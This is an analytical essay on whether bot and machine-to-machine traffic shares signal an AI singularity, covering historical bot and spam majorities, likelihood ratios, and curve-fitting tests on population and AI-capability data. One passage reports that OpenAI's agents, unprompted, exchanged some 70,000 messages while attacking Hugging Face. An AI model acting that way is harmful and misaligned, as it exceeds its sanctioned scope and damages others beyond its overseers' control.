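There is less direct evidence of agents communicating than of bots fetching pages. The best-known example of agents communicating is Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and invited people to watch. Agents there discussed consciousness and founded a religion, and some spectators took this for the beginning of a machine society.

People were more involved in the Moltbook forum than they seemed. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that a person could easily post while posing as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to use timing to distinguish human-prompted posts from autonomous ones. Many agents checked the forum at regular intervals, so irregular gaps between an account's posts suggested that a person was prompting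 it. Li examined six episodes that had attracted wide attention and could not trace any to a clearly autonomous agent.

Agents could still have written thousands of dull replies on Moltbook by themselves, even if people prompted the few posts that became famous. A count of messages would then measure the volume correctly, but newspaper readers would get the wrong idea of what agents do when left alone.

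The July break-in at Hugging Face produced a smaller but more important set of messages. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, so this is the clearest known case of machines communicating at length for a purpose that no person had given them.

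Seventy thousand messages would not show up in any measure of volume. Cloudflare's network handled an average of 81 million requests per second in 2025, so it handled that many requests in less than a thousandth of a second.

### The shares side by side

The shares in the table are as published, except those for June 2025, December 2025 and mobile data, which are calculated from published figures.

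| Unit | Automated share | Date | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for pages | 57.5% | June 2026 | Cloudflare's network | Shrivastava |
| Requests for pages | 53% | December 2025 | Cloudflare's network | Belson |
| Requests for pages | At least 62.5% | June 2025 | Cloudflare's network | Belson |
| Web requests of all types | About a third | 2026 | Cloudflare's network | flyingpenguin |
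| Web traffic | 51% | 2024 | Imperva's customers | Imperva |
| Web traffic | 42% | 2024 | Akamai's network | Thubron |
| Page views | About 35% | 2025 | Wikimedia | Tech Times |
| Most expensive traffic | About 65% | 2025 | Wikimedia | Tech Times |
| Bytes of mobile data | At most about a quarter, if people watch all the video | 2025 | Mobile networks worldwide | Ericsson |

Nobody measures the share of exchanges in which machines are at both ends and act for their own purposes, although this is the figure that matters most to the argument about a singularity. Cloudflare can see that a bot has requested a page, but not whether a person had asked it to find a cheap flight. The company that runs the bot may know what the person asked for, but it can't see what the website's software did with the page request.

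Cloudflare has taken a small step towards recording the purpose of automated traffic. Since July 2026 it has given the label "intermediary" to verified agents that many different people can operate, and "direct" to bots that a single operator runs for itself. Counting traffic by label would give a rough idea of how much of it begins with a person's request. But Cloudflare verifies only bots that are honest about who they are and what they do, and agents pursuing their own purposes might not seek the label.

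## Testing the machine-to-machine share as a marker

A machine majority does not by itself show that a singularity has begun. Before 2024, machines had already accounted for most web visits, email, traffic inside data centres and connections to the internet, and no singularity followed. Two of these majorities later disappeared, though one returned after a year.

### Four earlier majorities

Incapsula, a website-security firm that is now part of Imperva, reported in 2012 that bots made 51% of visits to the sites on its network. Its next report, Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013), covered 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites over 90 days. That share is higher than the one Cloudflare announced in June 2026, although Incapsula counted visits and Cloudflare counted page requests. Incapsula thought most of the growth came from search engines revisiting pages more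 often and from new marketing tools, some of which crawled a site 30 to 50 times a day. MPR News' *In a battle for web traffic, bad bots are going after grandma* (2014) described this traffic as "bots talking to other bots", almost the same words Thubron used about AI agents twelve years later.

People regained the majority in 2015, when they made 51.5% of the 19 billion visits in Incapsula's sample, according to Imperva's *Human’s Take Back the Web* (2015). In 2016 bots were the majority again, at 51.8%, according to Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016*. If a bot majority marked a singularity, one would have begun by 2012, ended in 2015 and begun again in 2016.

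Email changed much faster. Spam made up 9% of messages in 2002, 40% in 2003 and 72% in 2004, according to EmailTray's *Email Spam Trends at a Glance*, which uses data from the security service MessageLabs. By 2010 it averaged 89%, or about 130 billion messages a day. Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, sent as much as 90% of spam in 2008, according to Symantec (2008). Spammers wanted people to read their messages, but any message that a filter deleted unread had gone from one machine to another without reaching a person.

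Spam's main effect was financial. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and earned spammers and their advertisers about $200 million worldwide. Spam no longer makes up most email. Kaspersky (2026) put its share at 45% in 2025, although Kaspersky's customers may receive a different mix of mail from MessageLabs' customers.

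Nobody can date when machine-to-machine traffic overtook human traffic inside data centres, because it was already ahead in the earliest figures. Cisco estimated that about 76% of data-centre traffic would stay inside the data centre throughout 2011 to 2016, according to eWeek. Only 17% went to end users in 2015, and most of the traffic came from work that users never see, such as making backups, according to Converge Digest's *Cisco forecasts cloud computing traffic*. Cisco's *Five things that are bigger than the internet* forecast that traffic inside data centres would reach nearly 15 zettabytes (15 trillion gigabytes) a year by 2021, more than five times the traffic on the internet. Companies moved much of their computing to the cloud in those years, but this changed little for people outside IT departments.

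The fourth majority was in connections. Cisco (2020) forecast that machine-to-machine connections, such as smart meters and connected cars, would grow from 33% of the total in 2018 to 50% in 2023. IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) estimated that the share had already passed half, at nearly 12 billion of 21.7 billion active devices. Cisco added that these connections had always carried less traffic than phones, televisions and PCs, but *The Explosive Growth of M2M Traffic*, a post on CCG's blog POTs and PANs, presented the forecast as one about more than half of all web traffic. A 2026 post on the same blog reports a much lower share of bytes. Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, put machine-to-machine communication at about 20% of network traffic that year.

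### What "for the first time" means

Prince announced in June 2026 that bots had passed people "for the first time in the Internet's history", according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). Cloudflare began classifying newer kinds of automated visitor only in 2025, so its chart doesn't go back far enough to support a claim about the whole history of the internet.

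Others had used the phrase "for the first time" before Prince. Incapsula said in 2015 that people were the majority for the first time, and IoT Analytics used the phrase about devices in 2020. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) said that bots had passed people in 2024 "for the first time in a decade", although Incapsula had found a bot majority in 2016. TechSpot covered that 2016 majority, writing that most website visitors were "once again" bots, but in June 2026 it called Prince's crossing the first in history.

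Each of these claims can match some set of records, because the records differ. Search Engine Land reports Prince as saying that bots long made up about 20% of internet traffic, but Incapsula's figure for 2013 was three times as high. Imperva's own figures also conflict. Incapsula's report attributes 38.5% of visits in 2013 to people, while Hasson (2024), in *Imperva 2024 Bad Bot Report*, attributes 57% of that year's traffic to them. The two series probably come from different customers or different detection software. Bots had passed people by 2012 in the first series, but did so only in 2024 in the second. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports a third date, 2023, from Imperva's owner Thales, although Imperva's figure for bot traffic that year was 49.6%.

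Anyone who reads that machines have done something for the first time should ask whose records the claim is based on and when those records begin.

### Why a crossing is cheap

Machines can take the majority while people still do nearly everything for themselves. Prince gives the example of a shopper who visits five websites and an AI agent that visits 5,000 to do the same errand. Let p be the fraction of errands that people delegate to agents. Agents then make 5,000p visits per errand on average, people make 5(1 − p), and the machine share is

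5,000p / (5,000p + 5(1 − p)).

The share is one half when machines and people make equal numbers of visits, so 5,000p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/1,001. Machines make most of the visits once people delegate more than about one errand in a thousand.

| Errands delegated | Machine share of visits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,001 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

If an agent makes k times as many visits as a person does for the same errand, machine visits equal human visits when agents handle one errand in k + 1. Agents need a smaller share of errands if other bots are already at work. Suppose crawlers and other old-fashioned bots make 80 visits for every 100 that people make. Agents then have to supply only the other 20, which takes about one errand in 5,000 if k is 1,000.

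The share can also jump even if people delegate no more errands. If people delegate one errand in 10,000 and a developer changes its agent to check 50,000 sites instead of 5,000, the machine share rises from 9% to 50%.

Prince's numbers are probably an extreme case. AI bots of every kind made 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, and people made very roughly 45%, so AI bots made about one request for every eleven from people. If agents made 1,000 times as many visits per errand as people, no more than about one errand in 11,000 could have been delegated. PitchBook, a financial-data company, estimates that about 1% of the work people could plausibly hand to agents now goes through them, according to Osmonbekov. If the same were true of errands on the web, agents would make at most about nine times as many visits per errand as people. PitchBook's estimate measures work in dollars,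 so it may be a poor guide to shopping trips, and some agents pass for people in Cloudflare's data. But even with a factor of nine, people would still do 90% of their errands themselves when machines began to make most of the visits.

Fan-out is also much older than AI agents. Cisco noted that a data centre may multiply a single search query a hundredfold by passing it to many servers.

### Why half is not special

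A 50% share of traffic means only that there are as many machine messages as human ones, though it sounds like a turning point because a 50% share decides elections.

If that ratio is r, the machine share is r / (1 + r). A share of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 1/9, 50% to a ratio of 1, and 90% to a ratio of 9. The ratio must therefore rise 81-fold for the share to go from 10% to 90%. That takes 6.3 years if the ratio doubles every year, and 2.1 years if it grows eightfold every year.

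If the ratio doubles every year from a starting share of 10%, the yearly shares are 10%, 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78%, 88% and 93%, which form an S-curve. The share climbs fastest around the halfway point, by 16 or 17 percentage points a year, so people are most likely to notice it then and feel that something has suddenly happened. But the ratio grows no faster in that year than in any other. It is also still doubling at the end, when the share rises only from 88% to 93%.

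Machine-to-machine communication could come to make up most internet traffic through steady growth alone. Estimates for 2020 put its share at 3% to 5%, and Nokia's estimate for 2026 is 20%. The ratio of machine-to-machine traffic to all other traffic therefore rose about sixfold in six years, from 0.04 to 0.25. If the ratio keeps growing at that rate, it will pass 1 by about the end of 2030. This date is only an illustration, because Nokia hopes to sell the equipment for this traffic and the 2020 and 2026 estimates may define it differently.

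The formula also helps to check forecasts. If the two figures that FlowingData compared had measured the same thing, bots would have been on course to reach 90% in about 15 months, so its guess of a year would have been reasonable. In Imperva's longer series, bots rose from 37% in 2019 to 51% in 2024, and its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) adds 53% for 2025. The ratio of bot to human traffic grew by about 11% a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace bots would need another 19 years to reach 90%.

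A fast crossing isn't unusual either. Between 2002 and 2004, the ratio of spam to other email rose about 26-fold. It then levelled off because spammers faced filters, police and a limited number of people willing to buy the pills they advertised.

### How much a crossing should change anyone's mind

To estimate the marker's likelihood ratio, we can suppose its hit rate is 95%. Whatever the false-alarm rate is, the hit rate shouldn't be much lower, because the old crawlers and scrapers would still generate traffic during a singularity.

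People will disagree about the false-alarm rate. In Incapsula's reports for 2012 to 2016, bots held the majority of traffic every year except 2015, which suggests a rate of around 80%. Imperva's other series shows no bot majority between 2013 and 2023, which seems to suggest a rate near zero, but the bot share had been rising for four years and reached 49.6% in 2023, so anyone extending that trend would have expected a majority soon, with or without a singularity. A rate of 90% for 2026 therefore seems about right.

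| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Someone at 1% moves to | Someone at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.1% | 21% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 32% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 4.6% | 54% |

The last row would make the crossing fairly good evidence, but it assumes that ordinary technological change had only a one-in-five chance of producing a bot majority by 2026. That is hard to defend, because bots had already been in the majority several times. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 is more reasonable, and someone who thought a singularity unlikely before June 2026 should still think so.

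The marker is even weaker if people can choose which unit to measure. If five independent measures of machine communication each had a 50% chance of showing a machine majority without a singularity, someone who accepted a majority on any of them as a sign of one would have a 97% chance of a false positive.

### The best reply

Defenders of the marker can answer that spam and sensors are the wrong comparison. A spam program sends a fixed message to a list of addresses and a thermostat reports the temperature, while an AI agent is given a goal and chooses its own steps. Tom's Hardware draws this distinction between agents and older bots. Thubron adds that agents increasingly decide what people see, so their choices have effects beyond the traffic they create.

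Agents are also becoming major users of some APIs, the channels that companies build for programs. According to Osmonbekov, agents send 70% of the data-retrieval commands that go through the API of Stripe, a payments company. At Alpaca, which provides share trading through an API, agents' share of monthly calls rose from single digits to 30% in one quarter. Rudy Yang, an analyst at PitchBook, describes a feedback loop in which companies build tools for agents, the tools let agents do more work, and this leads more companies to build tools for them.

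Agents do differ from other bots in choosing their own steps, so a measure of agent traffic would warrant a lower estimated false-alarm rate than a count of all bots. But Cloudflare's figure mostly counts bots that aren't agents. Even within AI-driven traffic, crawlers collecting training data made up 67.5% of what HUMAN Security saw. Agents that pass for people are also counted as human, so the measured machine share could fall as agents improve, even while the true share rises.

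Yang's loop will also end once every company that wants such tools has them, because it spreads agents to more companies without making the agents better at designing machines. He thinks agents can't participate fully in the online economy until someone solves the problems of payment and liability.

People have claimed before that machines were about to become independent. Campus Technology's *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage* (2009) reports that Symantec's researchers predicted botnets would become autonomous in 2010, with each hijacked computer able to rewrite its own code so that the network could survive. But spam volume dropped by 58% on Christmas Day 2010, and TV Technology's *Spam E-mails Decline to 34-month Low* (2011) reports that MessageLabs traced the decline to just three botnets going quiet. If those botnets had been able to rewrite themselves to survive, they should have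 been less likely to go quiet.

### A stricter marker

The defender's reply suggests a better marker, which would count only exchanges that one machine starts and another reads, and that change how machines are built without a person reviewing the change first. These exchanges are the part of machine communication that could drive an intelligence explosion.

People give standing instructions to every agent in a laboratory, so a general instruction to improve the training software shouldn't disqualify an exchange under the first condition, provided that an AI system chose the particular task. If a researcher asked for the particular change, the exchange counts as started by a person.

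The machine-to-machine share should be measured in changes rather than messages, since an agent might send ten messages or 10,000 to make one change. Changes also differ in importance, so they should be weighted by their effect. Suppose a developer makes 400 changes in a quarter, which together cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by 20%. AI systems chose, made and approved 100 of them, but these were minor and account for only one of the 20 percentage points. The machine share is then 25% by number but 5% by effect.

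This information would have to come from a developer's records, not from web traffic. The records would need to show who or what proposed each change, who reviewed it, and how long the review took. Review time matters because someone who approves 10,000 lines of code in a minute hasn't reviewed them. Measuring the changes' effect would also require training models with and without them, and an outside auditor would need access to both the records and the tests. The result would be close to a measure of automated AI research, but limited to the part that people don't check.

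No particular share would be a meaningful threshold here either, so the alarm should depend on feedback. One version would require the gains from unreviewed changes to grow for three consecutive quarters without an increase in the computing power used for research. A share near zero would count against a singularity of this kind, and so would gains that shrink from one quarter to the next. The developer could also stop all unreviewed changes for a month. If progress continued at the same pace, the loop between machines would not be driving it.

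None of the four earlier majorities would have counted under this marker. The automatic tuning programs that have tested settings for AI models for years wouldn't count either, since a person starts the search and decides which settings to keep. Nor would the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged around the July break-in, because the agents were attacking a company rather than redesigning a machine. The break-in was alarming for other reasons, and tracking the loss of control over AI would require a separate marker.

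The stricter marker would also miss some singularities. A developer might keep people signing off on every change long after they had stopped understanding them, or might refuse to share its records. Suppose the marker catches half of true cases and gives false alarms in 2% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is then 25, and an alarm would raise a 1% probability to 20%. But nobody has published such a measurement, so no track record supports the 2% figure. If the false alarm rate were actually 10%, the ratio would fall to 5, and an alarm would raise the probability only to about 5%.

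## Telling runaway growth from steady growth in a series of data

Testing any marker that depends on feedback means determining the shape of a curve. A fast-rising quantity may be growing exponentially, which is compatible with gradual change, or hyperbolically, which would take it to infinity at a finite date if the trend continued. The two look alike over a short period, and people have repeatedly fitted hyperbolic curves to data that soon stopped following them. The best-known date for infinity predicted by such a fit was 13 November 2026.

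### One equation for both kinds of growth

Both kinds of growth follow from

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where x is the quantity, t is time, a sets the pace and b is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b. If b is 0, the rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is greater than 0, the rate rises as x grows, and the solution is

x = [ab(t* − t)]^(−1/b)

which is infinite at the date t*.

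Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years and b is 0, every later one takes eight years too. If b is 1, the doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years and so on, and x becomes infinite after 16 years. If b is only 0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and x becomes infinite after about 120 years. In that case the doubling time halves only after ten doublings, when x has grown a thousandfold, so a weak runaway is very hard to tell from exponential growth.

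The practical test is to find when a series reached 2, 4, 8 and 16 times its starting value and compare the gaps between those dates. Constant gaps mean exponential growth. Shrinking gaps are necessary for a runaway, but they don't prove one. Kendiukhov gives a counterexample in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the series' value, x. If x starts at 2 and first doubles in eight years, the next doublings take 4.7, 3.3 and 2.6 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their total has no limit, so x never becomes infinite. In a runaway whose doubling times keep halving, such as 8, 4 and 2 years, the total is finite. An observer needs at least three doublings to tell the two patterns apart, and more if the data are noisy.

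The mechanism behind growth can sometimes rule out infinity without any need to examine the data. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of feedback takes shrinks towards zero. If every generation of AI takes six months to build, AI's ability can't become infinite by any finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

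### Which graph to draw

On an ordinary graph, almost any fast growth seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge. A logarithmic vertical axis, on which 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced, makes different kinds of growth much easier to tell apart. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards, and an S-curve bends downwards. An upward bend rules out growth at a single constant rate, but it could also come from Kendiukhov's counterexample or from a single switch to a faster constant rate.

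A plot of 1/x gives a sharper test. If b is 1, 1/x falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. In the example with doublings of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, 1/x is 1 at the start, 1/2 in year 8, 1/4 in year 12 and 1/8 in year 14, and a line through those points reaches zero in year 16. Under exponential growth, 1/x flattens out and never reaches zero. Physicists use this plot to study phase transitions, such as when a material becomes magnetic. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, applies it to world population and knows of no earlier demographic paper that did.

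A third method plots the logarithm of x against the logarithm of the time remaining until t*. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line for any positive b, but the analyst has to choose t* before drawing the graph, and a wrong choice can still give a convincing fit. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, made this plot for world population with t* set at 2030, 2040 and 2050. The line had a different slope each time, and all three fits captured the recent acceleration.

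### Comparing curves fairly

A formula with more adjustable numbers can usually fit past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula is right. A better test is to fit each formula to the early part of the series and see which one best predicts the later part. Leaving out points from the middle only tests whether a formula can fill gaps, which an exponential and a hyperbola may do equally well.

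The hyperbola and the exponential must also be fitted by minimising the same kind of error, as two blog posts about METR's time horizons show. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* claimed that these horizons were heading for infinity, on a date that ranged from 6 November 2025 to 11 December 2027 depending on the exponent. In one version, the hyperbola's total squared error was about a sixth of the exponential's.

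A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than…*, found that the blogger had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. A 10% error on a two-minute horizon counts as much as a 10% error on a two-hour one when a curve is fitted to logarithms, whereas a fit to the raw numbers depends almost entirely on the last few points. The exponential had half the hyperbola's error when both were fitted to the raw numbers, and its advantage was much larger when both were fitted to the logarithms. The blogger agreed and corrected the post. The reply also found that an S-curve and a faster-than-exponential curve fitted about as well as the exponential, so the data could not show what would happen next.

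A break test checks whether a series changed pace at some date. The analyst takes logarithms of the data, fits one straight line to the whole series, then fits lines with different slopes before and after the date, and sees whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. If the analyst chose the date in advance, a difference of two standard errors between the slopes is reasonable evidence of a change. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. If the analyst searched the series for the date with the most impressive change, a large difference is more likely to arise by chance, so the threshold should be about three standard errors. Even a difference that large shows only that the pace changed once.

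### Infinite population on a Friday

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the general equation, b is then 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The typical error was only 7%, and the stated uncertainty in the date was 5.5 years either way. Taking 0.87 of 2026 literally gives 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday.

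The date was a joke, but von Foerster and colleagues had a reason for the formula. Most animals compete for food, so a larger population grows more slowly. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might instead become better at keeping its members alive and grow faster.

They also calculated that, with the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures only measure how close the earlier dates would have been to the one calculated in 1960. All the dates depend on the same formula continuing to hold, so their convergence doesn't show that the forecast passed repeated tests.

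The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions. The formula's values are for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −12% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | −7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +240% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | +480% |

For more than thirty years, anyone who compared only the total world population with the 1960 doomsday forecast would have found it on or ahead of schedule. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its predicted date, although the forecast calculated with the 1960 constants was almost equal to the actual population by then.

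The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, when the formula required 2.1%. Population was still ahead of the formula in 1987 only because of the faster growth before 1974. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s, which is right for the growth rate but about twenty years too early for total population.

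The doubling times show the same pattern. Population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two and 47 years to grow from two to four, which looked like runaway growth. The next doubling, to eight billion, took about 48 years, while the formula predicted 27.

The formula stopped fitting the data because the feedback between technology and population growth stopped working. For most of history, better technology meant more food and therefore more people. In the last century or so, people in most of the world got richer and had fewer children, so a larger and more inventive population no longer grew faster. The formula would have failed soon afterwards anyway. By 2020 it required the population to double in about three and a half years, which would have taken two births for every girl and woman alive, whatever her age.

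There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the 1960 curve from a more general growth equation by assuming that the feedback term is small. That term is large near the date when the curve reaches infinity, so the derivation no longer holds there. The curve can therefore be a good approximation for centuries and still give the wrong date.

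Von Foerster and colleagues were reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. That 4% is measured in years, but their formula has population doubling infinitely many times in that time.

### Later dates for infinity

Most people who have refitted the population curve since 1960 have given a later date for it to reach infinity. Yakovenko, using data up to 2023, found that population followed a hyperbola from about 1700 to 2000 that would reach infinity in 2030. On his plot of 1/N, where a hyperbola is a straight line, the points leave the line after 2000. He therefore adds a term that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The added term fits the recent slowdown well, but the formula produces the fall because it is symmetric about its peak. The peak is also probably too low. Population was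 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by about 70 million a year, so it would pass 8.23 billion by 2026.

Johansen and Sornette fitted world population, world output and several stock-market indices, and concluded that all of them pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because stock prices depend on output and output depends on population, so the series are not fully independent. The dates also varied a lot with the method. Their simplest fit to population gave 2078, and adding oscillations gave 2056 or 2079, with nearly the same quality of fit. For the Dow Jones index of American share prices, they discarded most of the fits because the parameters fell outside the range they expected. *End of the world in 2026?* includes an interactive version of the 1960 curve that lets readers try different fits, and a doomsday around 2100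 also fits reasonably well.

Population growth had peaked by 1970, thirty years before Johansen and Sornette wrote. They interpreted the slowdown as the rounding-off that happens near any real singularity, since nothing physical becomes infinite. They may be right, but then either faster or slower growth would count in favour of their hypothesis. Their forecast for the Dow is easier to check. They expected it to reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. It ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to grow to two and a half times its May 2024 level in little more than two years.

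Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used world output instead of population because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity for innovation. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, representing events like the Black Death, so that his model could produce thousands of alternative histories. Actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these, which is a very good fit. Run forward from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

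According to the model, the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is a good reason not to take such probabilities literally, because it assumes the equation has the correct form. Roodman tested the form by fitting the model only to the data before each date and checking where the next value fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the values would be spread evenly across the percentiles, but those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. Growth sped up more than the model predicted during industrialisation and has since been slower and steadier. This held-out test is more informative than the close fit to the whole series, and it counts against the model's explosion date of 2047.

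*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, explains the slowdown. New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more people looking for them. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people. Once that stopped, there was no reason for growth to keep accelerating, and it hasn't since 1880. The acceleration could return if more output again led to more people having ideas.

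Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, revisited the list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that he and Kurzweil had interpreted differently. Modis treats the milestones as equally important, so a shorter gap before the next one means more change per year. An S-curve and an exponential fit the list about equally well except at its latest point, where the exponential is too high. But the S-curve puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential put five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

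Modis calls the second curve exponential because he counts time in milestones. In calendar years, each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the growth is runaway and would reach infinitely many milestones by about 2022. That date has passed, and Modis says that none of the five milestones appeared. The test's weakness is that Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. He says that nothing since the mid-1990s compares with DNA, nuclear energy or the internet, but someone else could nominate the smartphone, gene editing and the chatbot, and the list has no rule for settling the disagreement.

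One of these forecasts, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, is a half-joking blog post from February 2026 with a countdown to a date in 2034. The blogger fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, including test scores, the price of using a model and the share of code that AI writes. For four of them, the hyperbola fitted best when it reached infinity at the latest date the search allowed, because such a distant date makes the curve almost a straight line. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour gave a definite date. The blogger concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate, but that people's excitement about them is accelerating.

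The blogger was right not to average the five dates, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The price series was already in logarithms, so a straight line there means exponential improvement. One of the other series had only two points. More seriously, the blogger compared the hyperbola only with a straight line, and a hyperbola will fit any upward-curving series better than a straight line does. For example, the best hyperbola fits the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which doubles every year, almost perfectly. It puts infinity about a year and a half after the last reading, although an exponential series has no such date. The count of papers may be exponential too.

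### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the AI series that people most often extrapolate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR found that the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days from 2023 onward. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, also gave a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 onward.

A single change of pace, without runaway growth, would produce doubling times much like the sequence 196, 131 and 89 days, because these are averages over overlapping periods. Suppose the horizon doubled every 300 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time would be about 180 days for 2019–2025, 117 days for 2023–2025 and 90 days for 2024–2025. The longer periods give higher figures only because they include more of the slow years.

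A runaway would require the doubling time to keep falling after 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months, which is longer than the 89-day estimate. This gives no evidence of continued shortening, though it doesn't show a slowdown either, because the two estimates may use different models and methods. METR had earlier compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted substantially better than the other two.

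Part of the speed-up may also come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so its successors still had most of this easier range to cover. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the same multiple may represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

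Others have argued that growth was about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. But METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the raw horizons. This is the same mismatch that had misled the blogger, and they acknowledge that the errors aren't directly comparable.

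A simple S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes. If growth was steepest two months before GPT-5's release, the ceiling should have been no more than about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had exceeded that by February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a version that is harder to dismiss, in which ability is the product of two S-curves. One is for the underlying language models and the other is for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting, then level off after the last. A long exponential trend may therefore depend on continued breakthroughs, and the trend alone can't show how many are left. Their fit put the steepest point for reasoning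 in June 2026. METR's current tasks may be unable to test this, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with that set. If the curve flattens now, the reason may be that the tasks are too short.

### An index without a unit

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published by Epoch, reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. An Epoch update from September 2026 gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one break followed by a steady slope. Runaway growth on this scale would look more like a rate that kept nearly doubling, from 8 points a year to 15,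 then 28, then 53.

But a change of scale alone could change the curve's shape, as it did with Hutter's chess scores. As Nguyen and Fithian note, Epoch doesn't tie its index to an outside quantity, the way METR ties its own to human working time. That lets Epoch combine very different benchmarks, but a point on the index has no meaning outside it. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If someone reported 1/(200 − score) instead, every model would keep its rank, but a steady rise of 14 points a year would become a hyperbola that reaches infinity in early 2029. If they reported 2^(score/14), the same rise would become exponential growth, doubling every year.

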